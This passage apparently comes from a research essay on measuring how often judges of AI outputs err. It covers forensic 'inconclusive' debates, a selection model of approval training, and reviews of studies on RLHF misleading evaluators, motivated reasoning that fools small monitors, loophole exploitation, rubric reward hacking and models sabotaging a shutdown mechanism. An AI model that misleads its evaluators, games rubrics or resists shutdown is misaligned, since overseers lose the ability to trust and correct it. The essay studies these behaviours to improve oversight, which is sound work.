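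| False-positive rate | Inconclusive counted as correct | Inconclusive dropped | Inconclusive counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases (Baldwin and colleagues) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Bullets (examiners who made eliminations) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Fingerprints | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Handwriting | 3.1% | 3.6% | 18% |

Counting the inconclusive answers as correct or dropping them makes fairly little difference to the error rate in absolute terms, but counting them as errors makes it much higher. In the oversight example, the three rates are 6.8%, 7.8% and 20%, respectively. According to Luby and Kadane, US guidance on medical diagnostic tests in effect treats the rates from counting all inconclusive answers as correct and all as errors as lower and upper bounds.

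Dropping cases can greatly change an error rate, even though it looks like a mild compromise. Some examiners in the bullet study never eliminated a pair on the basis of fine marks, perhaps because their laboratories forbid it. When the bullets came from different guns, their only definite answers were false identifications. Their false-positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 100% if those answers are dropped.

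#### Whether inconclusive answers reflect the evidence

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found that inconclusive answers were much more common when two items had been fired by different guns than by the same gun. In the study by Baldwin and colleagues, examiners gave inconclusive answers for 1% of same-gun pairs and 34% of different-gun pairs. If inconclusive answers came only from poor marks, one might expect the two rates to be about equal. Laboratory rules against elimination explain part of the difference, but Hofmann and colleagues don't think they explain all of it.

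*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) also found that inconclusive answers were more common when the guns were different. The study's 228 examiners were right more than 99% of the time when they gave a definite answer, but they correctly eliminated only 63.5% of the different-gun pairs when inconclusive answers are counted in the total. A defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet would often have got "inconclusive" instead of an elimination.

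Hofmann and colleagues propose reporting two rates. An examiner error rate would not count inconclusive answers as errors, since professional guidelines allow them. A process error rate would count them, since the process failed to tell the two possibilities apart. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, similarly distinguish whether an analyst followed the method from how well the method discriminates. The distinction is useful in oversight too. A judge who approves the finance-only summary on a defensible reading has made no error, but a manager who wanted all the risks still receives an inadequate summary.

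#### The case for inconclusive answers

Defenders of the existing studies object to treating "inconclusive" as a potential error. In an earlier article, Dror and Scurich suggested that a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in the study, could decide which items were truly inconclusive. Weller and Morris (2020), in *Commentary on "(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science"*, reply that this replaces accuracy with agreement and is circular, because it assumes that examiners are accurate in order to test whether they are. (Morris also co-authored the Baldwin study.) They cite a pair of items from the same gun that 10 examiners identified and 16 called inconclusive. A majority rule would count the 10 correct identifications as errors.

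Scurich and Dror reply that a correct answer isn't enough if the evidence didn't justify it, since an examiner could reach it by flipping a coin. A cartridge case run over by dozens of vehicles and then left in a sewer for months may contain no usable information, in which case "inconclusive" is the only correct response. Examiners who reach different conclusions about the same evidence can't all be right. If the marks on a pair justify an identification, the examiners who called that pair inconclusive were wrong.

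Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, argues instead that an inconclusive answer is a "void". The examiner has declined to make a claim, so there is nothing to compare with the truth, and calling the answer an error requires a value judgement about what the examiner should have said. In the handwriting dispute, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) add in *Reply to Kukucka* that their study doesn't count inconclusive answers as correct either, because these answers also lower the rate of correct decisions.

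The defenders are right that a 1.0% false-positive rate is an accurate count of false identifications per comparison, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that examiners were right 99% of the time. Weller and Morris suggest publishing separate rates for wrong, correct and inconclusive answers, which in the Baldwin study would be 1.0%, 65.2% and 33.7% for different-gun pairs. This also seems to be the best proposal for oversight studies. The worked example would show 6.8% recorded errors, 13.2% excused disagreements and 80% agreement with the reference answer, and readers could work out the bounds.

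The rest of the defence applies less well to judges of AI outputs. An examiner who says "inconclusive" abstains before learning the answer, whereas a judge who approved the summary that omitted the indemnity made a definite claim, which the adjudicator later decided not to count. The charge of circularity does apply to studies that use panel disagreement to define which tasks are ambiguous.

Luby and Kadane try to avoid scoring individual answers. They compare how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners with how much it varies between items, and attribute a matching share of the inconclusive answers to the examiners. The cause is probably the examiners when two out of eight call everything inconclusive, and probably the item when all eight call the same one inconclusive. In oversight studies, this method would help find judges with unusually many excused verdicts, but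 if every judge missed the same clause on page 40, their errors would be attributed to the task.

There is also some evidence that people use the "inconclusive" category differently when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center hid test items in examiners' ordinary casework. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that, according to a 2025 analysis, examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Only three of 11 examiners spotted the tests in each part of the study, other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. If the effect is real, the rate of inconclusive answers in a declared test would not carry over to casework. Excusal rates could have the same problem when adjudicators know that someone will check their classifications.

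## How optimised outputs come to rely on ambiguity

The missing indemnity is an excusable-looking error, a fault that someone can defend with a plausible but unsupported reading of the task. A judge may approve such errors more often than plain mistakes, so training on the judge's approval tends to remove the plain mistakes first and leave the excusable-looking ones. This can happen before an adjudicator excuses any of them, and even if nobody intends to deceive.

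### Selection by approval

In each cycle of training on approval, the model writes many outputs, the judge approves some, and the developer adjusts the model to make outputs like the approved ones more likely. The adjustment depends only on the judge's verdict, so training reinforces faulty outputs as much as sound ones if the judge approves them.

A simple version of the process has three types of output (sound, plainly wrong and excusable-looking) and a judge who passes each type at a fixed rate. After each round, the share of each type changes as follows:

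new share = old share × pass rate ÷ average pass rate

Suppose the task is hard. At first, 5% of outputs are sound, 75% are plainly wrong and 20% contain an error that looks excusable. The judge passes these types at rates of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.70. In the first round, multiplying each type's share by its pass rate gives 0.0475, 0.075 and 0.14, which add up to an average pass rate of 0.2625. Dividing each product by that average gives the second row of the table.

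| Hard task | Sound | Plainly wrong | Excusable-looking | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 75% | 20% | 26% |
| After one round | 18% | 29% | 53% | 57% |
| After two rounds | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| After three rounds | 38% | 1% | 61% | 79% |

The model's share of sound outputs has risen from one in 20 to more than one in three. But the judge now approves 79% of its outputs, about twice the share that is sound. Almost all the remaining errors look excusable.

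On an easier task, where 60% of outputs are initially sound, 30% plainly wrong and 10% excusable-looking, three rounds with the same judge leave about 94% sound, 6% excusable-looking and almost none plainly wrong. In both cases about 99% of the remaining errors are excusable-looking, because each round makes plain errors seven times rarer relative to excusable-looking ones (0.70 ÷ 0.10). We can therefore infer little about how many errors remain from the share that are excusable-looking.

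More training with the same judge would help on the hard task. Excusable-looking errors spread only while their pass rate is above the average, and their share is already falling by the third round. Sound outputs would outnumber them after five rounds and make up 84% of the total after ten. This depends on the judge passing sound outputs at a higher rate than excusable-looking errors. If the judge passed both at a rate of 0.95, there would still be four excusable-looking errors for every sound output, however long the training lasted.

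The model also assumes that a judge will easily pass faults that are easy to excuse. This is plausible, since a loosely worded request gives the judge no definite standard to check against and gives an adjudicator room for another reading. But a judge may also pass an error that has no excuse, for example by missing a clause on page 40. Selection favours whatever the judge passes, so it would preserve these hidden errors too.

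Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general form of this rule, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each output a score for some trait, and let its weight be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the output, then

change in the average trait score = Cov(weight, trait score)

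where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A trait spreads when outputs that have it gain more probability than outputs that lack it, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. In the first round of the hard task, excusable-looking errors have a weight of 0.70 ÷ 0.2625, or 2.67. The covariance is 0.20 × 2.67 − 0.20 = 0.33, which is the rise from 20% to 53%.

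Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions after seeing a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but training also changed how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model, and the equation tracked this change closely. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so researchers can't use it to predict which traits will correlate with approval and have to measure that for each judge and task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

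### The excusal rate after training

Suppose adjudicators excuse 80% of the excusable-looking errors that the judge passed and 10% of the plain ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs on the hard task. It leaves out the few sound outputs that the judge wrongly rejects.

| Hard task, per 10,000 outputs | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 2,150 | 4,286 |
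| Excused as interpretive disagreement | 1,195 | 3,424 |
| Recorded as judge errors | 955 | 862 |
| Excusal rate | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The number of false passes doubles, while the number recorded falls by a tenth. The judge and the adjudicators apply the same standards as before. The share of faulty outputs that the judge passes rises from 23% to 69% only because most faulty outputs are now of the type it tends to miss.

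Researchers who measured the excusal rate before training might try to correct for it with the error-rate formula. With a rate of 0.56, they would estimate about 1,940 false passes from the 862 on record, which is less than half the true number. They would need to measure the rate again on the trained model's outputs.

On the easier task, the excusal rate also rises to 0.80, from 0.59, but training does reduce false passes, from 1,000 to 438 per 10,000 outputs. Recorded errors fall by a larger proportion, from 410 to 88, so the record exaggerates a real improvement. On the hard task, the record shows an improvement in false passes that did not happen.

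### The argument about automated research

Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They set aside the possibility that the agents are scheming, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming.
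2. Producing that estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system where it could do serious harm, so they must decide how much indirect tests reveal. They must also combine many results that may share the same hidden mistake.
3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgement will make systematic errors on these tasks, and human reviewers are unlikely to catch them.
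4. These errors will be harder to find than those of human researchers. One reason is that training for approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, share weights and training data, produce more work than people can review, and use arguments that people can't follow.
5. Most fields correct such errors by trying things out. Here, a developer who acted on an overconfident assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

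They conclude that the assessment could look compelling and still be catastrophically wrong.

For adjudicators, the important point in the second premise is that reasonable experts may disagree on a task even when human judgement of it is not systematically flawed. For example, deciding whether an image contains a bus is a fuzzy task, but people do it well. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in.

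An adjudicator who confuses the two properties might excuse a verdict because "reasonable experts disagree about this sort of work". Suppose an agent designs a test for scheming, and a reviewer approves it. Experts may well disagree about how much the test would reveal about a more capable system. But if the agent has given the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model (an example from the paper), the approval is wrong under any sensible reading of the reviewer's task. The experts' real disagreement about the test's relevance makes it easier to excuse the reviewer for missing the file name.

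The selection model supports the fourth premise's claim about optimisation, but it also shows that training on approval can make sound work much more common. The extent of the danger depends on how often agents produce sound research to begin with, and on whether reviewers prefer it to research with subtle faults. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure either. Their examples of current errors include convincing but false proofs and exaggerated claims about unfinished work, and they say many of these errors are still relatively easy to catch. They propose studying the harder cases with tasks like those in sandwiching experiments, or with finished research too recent for the agents to know about.

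### An early experiment and the dispute over it

Bowkis and colleagues reason about future systems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect directly in people judging the work of much weaker models. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well with a reward model that imitates human approval. They tested whether this training makes the model's errors harder for people to detect.

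Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. They trained one reward model for this task on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general chat preferences. In the second, the language model wrote programs, and they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

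Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' work, depending on the setting, but its correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues used only items that the models got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

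| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline results were the rises of 24.1 points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. People used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

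Training changed the model's errors. Before training, an argument might support one answer at the start and the other by the end. Afterwards, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed all the evaluators' tests and were also harder to read.

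The selection model predicts a change of this kind, but these errors were hard to spot rather than open to interpretation. The story questions had marked answers, and the programs had to pass a fixed set of tests. Wen and colleagues did not ask anyone to decide whether the wrong approvals were excusable, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about excusal rates.

#### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique listed at ICLR 2026, argue that serious bugs may explain much of that paper's result. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check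 whether it was right.

The researchers first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70% during training instead of falling.

However, the missing text can't be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. They suggest that the effect was fragile and depended on details of the set-up.

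The researchers reran only the version with the general reward model. They also found cut-off inputs in the programming task but did not retrain a model on that task. They did not repeat the human study either, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's errors. That model still gets about three questions in ten wrong, and those wrong answers could be unusually convincing.

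Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately built flawed supervision into the experiment to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They add that cutting off long inputs is common practice, and that judges in earlier debate studies had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

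The critique seems right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to give both models the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates incentives to mislead. The original result is better evidence about an extreme case, in which the model can rarely find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. Selection then depends mostly on how convincing an answer sounds. The repair made correct answers easier to produce and to reward, and accuracy improved, much as it does on the easier task in the selection model.

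### When judges expect the AI to be right

The selection model keeps the judge's pass rates fixed, but in practice a judge may notice that a model has improved and start to trust it more.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The model's answer was right on three of the four. After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Arguments for both options did not improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they helped when the model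 was wrong.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time. On average, their research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group that earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time.

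Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In one question, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, so someone who confirmed the AI's account of the rest of the sentence would learn nothing about which option was right. Likewise, a judge of the summary that omits the indemnity might check every clause it mentions, find each one described accurately, and become more confident in the summary.

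They also reanalysed the exam questions from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Part of that experiment's success on those questions might therefore come from a simple strategy, in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI said. This strategy can beat both the person and the AI working alone, but it doesn't catch AI errors on subjects the person knows nothing about.

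Neither study trained a model on the evaluators' verdicts, and both used older models and questions with verified answers. But if trust does grow as a model improves, selection becomes less effective. Suppose that on the hard task the judge passes 70% of excusable-looking errors in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Sound outputs then reach 30% instead of 38%. Adjudicators may also know the model's reputation, and if they expect its work to be good, they have another reason to look for an interpretation under which it is.

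### Learned justifications

A model that writes out its reasoning can provide an excuse for an error along with the output, so an adjudicator who wants to excuse the error may no longer have to think of one.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model to behave in certain ways and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. Some of the behaviours were harmful, but others were ordinary preferences, such as choosing a larger payment later over a smaller one now. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and in its reasoning it increasingly reinterpreted them or played down the conflict. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, and it could mislead a reader even if it accurately recorded how the model reached its answer.

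Howe and Carroll then asked another small model, acting as a monitor, whether each answer complied with the principles. The monitor correctly flagged some answers when it saw them alone but approved them when it could also see the reasoning, and this happened more often as training progressed. A larger monitor was hardly ever misled, which suggests that a capable judge can resist justifications from a weaker model. They note that developers often prefer small monitors because they are cheaper and faster.

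More recent work suggests that teaching a model rules can affect how it justifies breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a set of written rules, then trained it further with rewards for breaking one. The earlier training slowed the model's learning of the forbidden behaviour but did not prevent it. Before nearly all its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules did not cover the case. A version without the earlier training did this for only about a third of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

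A model trained on rules may therefore break them less openly, using an argument about what they mean to justify the violation. An adjudicator could easily mistake this argument for a real question of interpretation. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded the violations and used a single, fairly small model, so their result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

In both experiments the justifications appeared after training. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found that some models exploited an ambiguous request simply because their instructions gave them a conflicting goal. For example, they told a model to keep as many gold rings as it could while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". One model handed over a single item in about two thirds of trials of this kind. When asked separately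 what the user wanted, it correctly answered more than one.

In another test, Choi and colleagues took a tax rule that could be read in two ways and swapped the tax rates attached to the two readings. A model with a settled view of the rule would keep the same reading after the swap, but some models tended to switch to whichever reading gave the lower tax. Not every model did this, and several usually gave the user more than one reading. The conflicting goal came from the instructions, so these results show what the models were able to do rather than what they would do unprompted.

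### Gaming written rubrics

An obvious remedy for loose requests is to write down what a good output must contain. Many developers now do this in training, where an AI judge checks each output against a rubric and the result becomes the reward. A rubric rules out some convenient readings of a request, but it also gives training a fixed target to optimise for.

Several papers from 2026 report that models learn to satisfy rubrics without doing better work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier signs of this, including models adding material that fooled the AI judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds that when an AI system writes the rubric directly from the request, a poor response can sometimes earn full marks.

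*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises scores by exploiting the judge's bias instead of improving the output's quality. A judge's readiness to accept convenient readings would count as such a bias.

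*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the problem by comparing the training reward with a quality measure that isn't used in training. If the reward rises and that measure doesn't keep up, the model is probably gaming the rubric. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to earn rewards with a fixed template.

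This remedy can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. A rubric for the manager's request might require a summary to state the main risks, fit on one page and use plain language. The summary without the indemnity clearly meets the second and third criteria, but whether it meets the first depends on how the judge reads "main risks". Leaving out criteria at random would not make the judge read that phrase more carefully. The separate measure of quality would reveal the omission only if whoever provides it knows that the summary should include the indemnity.

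## Testing whether the task supports the reading

An adjudicator can check two of the three conditions for a defensible reading, that the task supports it and that the verdict follows from it, without knowing what the judge was thinking. These two checks often settle a dispute, because approving an output that fails under every reading the task supports is an error whatever the judge had in mind.

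### Asking readers who see only the task

Adjudicators and other readers who know the judge's verdict may look for a meaning of the request that fits it. To avoid this, an adjudicator can show several competent readers the request and any instructions and background the judge had, but not the output, the judge's verdict or the reference answer. Each reader then writes down what a good answer must contain.

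Suppose ten managers who deal with supply contracts read the request for a one-page summary of the main risks and say what they think "main risks" means. Some will probably say ways of losing money, and others will say any serious harm to the company. If nobody says it means the risks that are easiest to explain on one page, that reading looks like an excuse.

Asking readers for their own interpretation of the task takes longer than showing them the disputed reading and asking whether it is reasonable, but it gives stronger evidence because people often accept an interpretation they would never have thought of. Suppose 95% of readers would accept a supported reading when shown it, and 60% would accept an unsupported one. One reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that the reading is supported by only 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60). If 30% would write down the supported reading unprompted and 2% the unsupported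 one, a single unprompted mention multiplies the odds by 15. In a group of ten, at least two readers would mention the supported reading about 85% of the time, and the unsupported one less than 2% of the time. These rates are invented, but the contrast should hold wherever people find it easier to agree with an interpretation than to think of it.

The readers' failure to mention a reading is weaker evidence, because if only 5% of readers would think of a legitimate reading, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will mention it. An adjudicator could then show them the disputed reading mixed in with several that the task clearly does not support. If they accept the unsupported readings about as often as the disputed one, their acceptance is very little evidence that the task supports it.

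#### Checking labels and writing them

*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) found a large gap between accepting an answer and producing it. The task was entity linking, in which an annotator marks the names in a text and matches each one to a Wikipedia page. Crowdworkers checked labels from two AI models and from the human annotators of eight standard datasets, and could accept each label, replace the Wikipedia page or remove the label.

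When all three sources gave the same label, three workers checked it, and in more than 95% of cases at least two of them accepted it. For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of their own, built from Reddit posts, for which annotators wrote labels from scratch. All three annotators agreed on 16% of those labels, and two of the three agreed on 26%.

One explanation is the default effect, the tendency to accept whatever option is already offered. Rejecting a label takes a deliberate decision, so a worker who is unsure may let it stand. The other explanation, which the researchers emphasise, is that exact matching is too strict. Two annotators who write labels from scratch may mark slightly different words or choose closely related Wikipedia pages, and a scoring program counts this as disagreement even if each would accept the other's label.

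The experiment can't separate the two causes, and part of the gap may come from neither. The two percentages come from different texts, and labels that three sources agree on are probably easier than average. However, the workers did not accept every label. In many of the datasets, they rejected about a tenth of the human annotators' labels, and they often accepted the AI models' labels at a higher rate.

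Because of the default effect, an adjudicator should give less weight to readings that people accepted only after seeing them. One manager may write "financial exposure" and another "anything that could cost us money", and strict matching would count these as two readings even though they mean the same thing. Someone who doesn't know the judge's verdict should therefore group equivalent answers before counting them.

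### Why popularity is not enough

Many readers can share a misreading. Suppose a lawyer asks for a list of "the consideration given by each party" to a contract. In contract law, consideration is what each side gives or promises in return for the other's promise. Ten readers without legal training might all take the phrase to mean what each party thought about before signing. Their agreement would not show that the lawyer's request supports that reading. Readers can also all skip the same sentence in a long set of instructions, and AI models trained on similar data may share assumptions.

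An unpopular reading can also be sound, perhaps because only one reader noticed who was asking. Readers' opinions are evidence about which readings the task supports, but the adjudicator also has to examine the reasons for each reading. Exam boards and courts don't settle similar disagreements between qualified people by counting opinions.

#### Marking errors in school exams

Two trained examiners can give the same essay different marks without either making a mistake. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* (2023), which the exams regulator for England wrote for A levels, therefore defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" given the student's answer, the marking criteria and the exam board's procedures. A reviewer takes these steps for each question:

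1. Correct any administrative error, such as a failure to mark an answer.
2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, check that the examiner gave the right one.
3. If the question requires academic judgement, first correct any mistakes that did not involve judgement. Then change the mark only if the examiner's judgement was unreasonable.

An examiner's judgement may be unreasonable if the marking is far too strict or lenient, ignores a point that any competent examiner would have credited, or seems to have no rationale. The reviewer starts from the challenged mark and does not ask whether another mark would be better. Ofqual explains that replacing one reasonable mark with another would give an unfair advantage to students who ask for a review.

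Following these steps in order would also help adjudicators in oversight studies. They can check whether the summary mentions the unlimited indemnity, but they have to use judgement to decide whether a modest late-payment penalty is a "main" risk. An adjudicator who checks the factual points first is less likely to excuse the missing indemnity clause because of a real dispute about the penalty.

The guidance also requires reviewers to record their reasons. It excludes anyone with a personal interest in the result, including someone whose pay depends on how many administrative errors they find. A decision-maker may ask a senior examiner for a report but must not accept it uncritically. Few of the adjudicators in the studies described above would meet the rule on personal interest, because many had designed the study or taken part in it.

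Even with such a rule, reviewers may change marks too readily. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reports that the number of GCSE grades changed on review rose by 52% in 2017, to 73,840. An Ofqual official said reviewers should correct errors and not give pupils the benefit of the doubt. The figure doesn't show how many of the changes were improper, and Ofqual attributed the rise largely to successful requests in English language and literature.

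The exam rule's presumption that the original mark was reasonable transfers less well to oversight studies. It makes sense for examiners whom the exam board has trained and monitored. But an oversight study is meant to test whether its judge is reliable, so presuming that the judge's decisions are reasonable would assume part of the answer.

#### The Bolitho test in medical negligence

In McCulloch (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated the usual test for negligence in diagnosis or treatment, which is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The practice need not be the most popular one. But under Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority, a decision from the 1990s, a court may in rare cases reject professional opinion that is "incapable of withstanding logical analysis".

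Those who rely on an opinion must show that it is sound. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, quoted in *Reasonable expectations of privacy in non-disclosure of familial genetic risk*, wrote that the court must be satisfied that the experts can demonstrate that their opinion "has a logical basis". Courts seldom find that experts can't do this. The Bolitho case concerned a two-year-old boy in hospital with croup. According to Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence*, the judges found the defence's medical opinion logical, so the doctor was not liable.

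Two opposing opinions can both pass the test. Stitt's *Manufactured consent* describes the evidence in McCulloch, where some responsible cardiologists would have prescribed a type of anti-inflammatory drug and others would not. Neither side's reasoning could be faulted. The same is true of the two main readings of "risks", since a manager could have a good reason for either.

The reading "risks that are easiest to explain" is much harder to justify logically, even if several readers accepted it when they saw it. Such a summary would not help the manager decide whether to sign, and a judge who applied the reading consistently would have to approve an easy-to-follow page that covered only trivial clauses. An adjudicator can test any disputed reading by asking what use the requester would have for the result and which other outputs the reading would make acceptable.

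### Changing the instruction

If unclear wording caused a verdict, clearer wording should change it. Researchers have tried a similar test on a different question, whether AI models resist being shut down.

Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, which might be a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested a simpler explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions without being told which took priority.

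In their version of the experiment, the model runs a command to get each problem. The third problem comes with a message that running the command again will shut down the machine. At that point, the model has not yet submitted its answers. A model counted as compliant only if it immediately ran the command again, so trying to save its work first counted as non-compliance. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1,000 runs of each version.

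| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. The last row supports their conclusion, since the models stopped resisting when shutdown no longer interfered with the task.

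Commenters on the post raised two objections. One was that an explicit order may outweigh a model's reason to avoid shutdown, in which case full compliance would not show that the earlier instructions were unclear. The other was that the advance warning was already fairly clear. If someone tells you to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who asks have your pen, you have no good reason to hide the pen.

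The second objection seems right about the 16% of runs in which the model had a warning and still did not comply at once. In 89% of those runs, the model considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This may explain what the model did, but an instruction to allow the shutdown gives that reading little support. The most successful wording also changed two things, by setting the priority and telling the model to keep running the command. Under Palisade's own clarified instructions, the model still resisted sometimes, including when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them.

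A change of wording can therefore affect a judge's behaviour without showing that the original was ambiguous. If the manager had added "and don't miss any unlimited indemnity", the judge would probably have rejected the summary that left it out. That would not excuse the judge for missing the clause under the original request.

To test an ambiguity explanation, researchers should reword the task to specify each reading without pointing to the fault. They could ask one group of judges to assess summaries of "the main financial risks" and another to assess summaries of "the main risks of every kind". If the original disagreement over the finance-only summary was interpretive, the first group should mostly approve that summary and the second should mostly reject it. Both groups should reject the summary that omits the indemnity. If judges approve that summary at similar rates under both wordings,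 the choice between these readings does not explain the error.

### Grading the output under each reading

Once the adjudicator knows which readings the task supports, someone who has not seen the judge's verdict can grade the output under each one. If the output fails under the reading the judge claims to have used, that reading can't justify approving it. If it fails under every supported reading, nobody has to decide which reading was best.

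A grader who finds an output borderline under some reading should record it as borderline instead of forcing a pass or a fail.

#### Customer-service agents that break the rules

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how misleading general disagreement can be. The study used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline or retail customer. The agent can change the company's database, and a written policy sets out when it may do so. In one episode, a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy does not allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and an AI judge passes the episode.

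Im ran 2,160 episodes and had two people label 120 of them without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's expected result. For each of the 120, they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it unchanged.

They agreed least about policy. After the first round they met to settle the criterion, then labelled policy compliance again independently. The table shows the results. The chance figures follow from the published agreement rates and the formula for kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance:

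kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Policy compliance | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Chance agreement | about 49% | about 63% |
| Kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |

The annotators disagreed on 42 episodes in the first round and 31 in the second, yet kappa fell slightly. Both had become more lenient, each marking at least 69% of episodes as compliant, which raised the level of agreement expected by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can fall even when annotators agree more often. Another statistic, which is less sensitive to this effect, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

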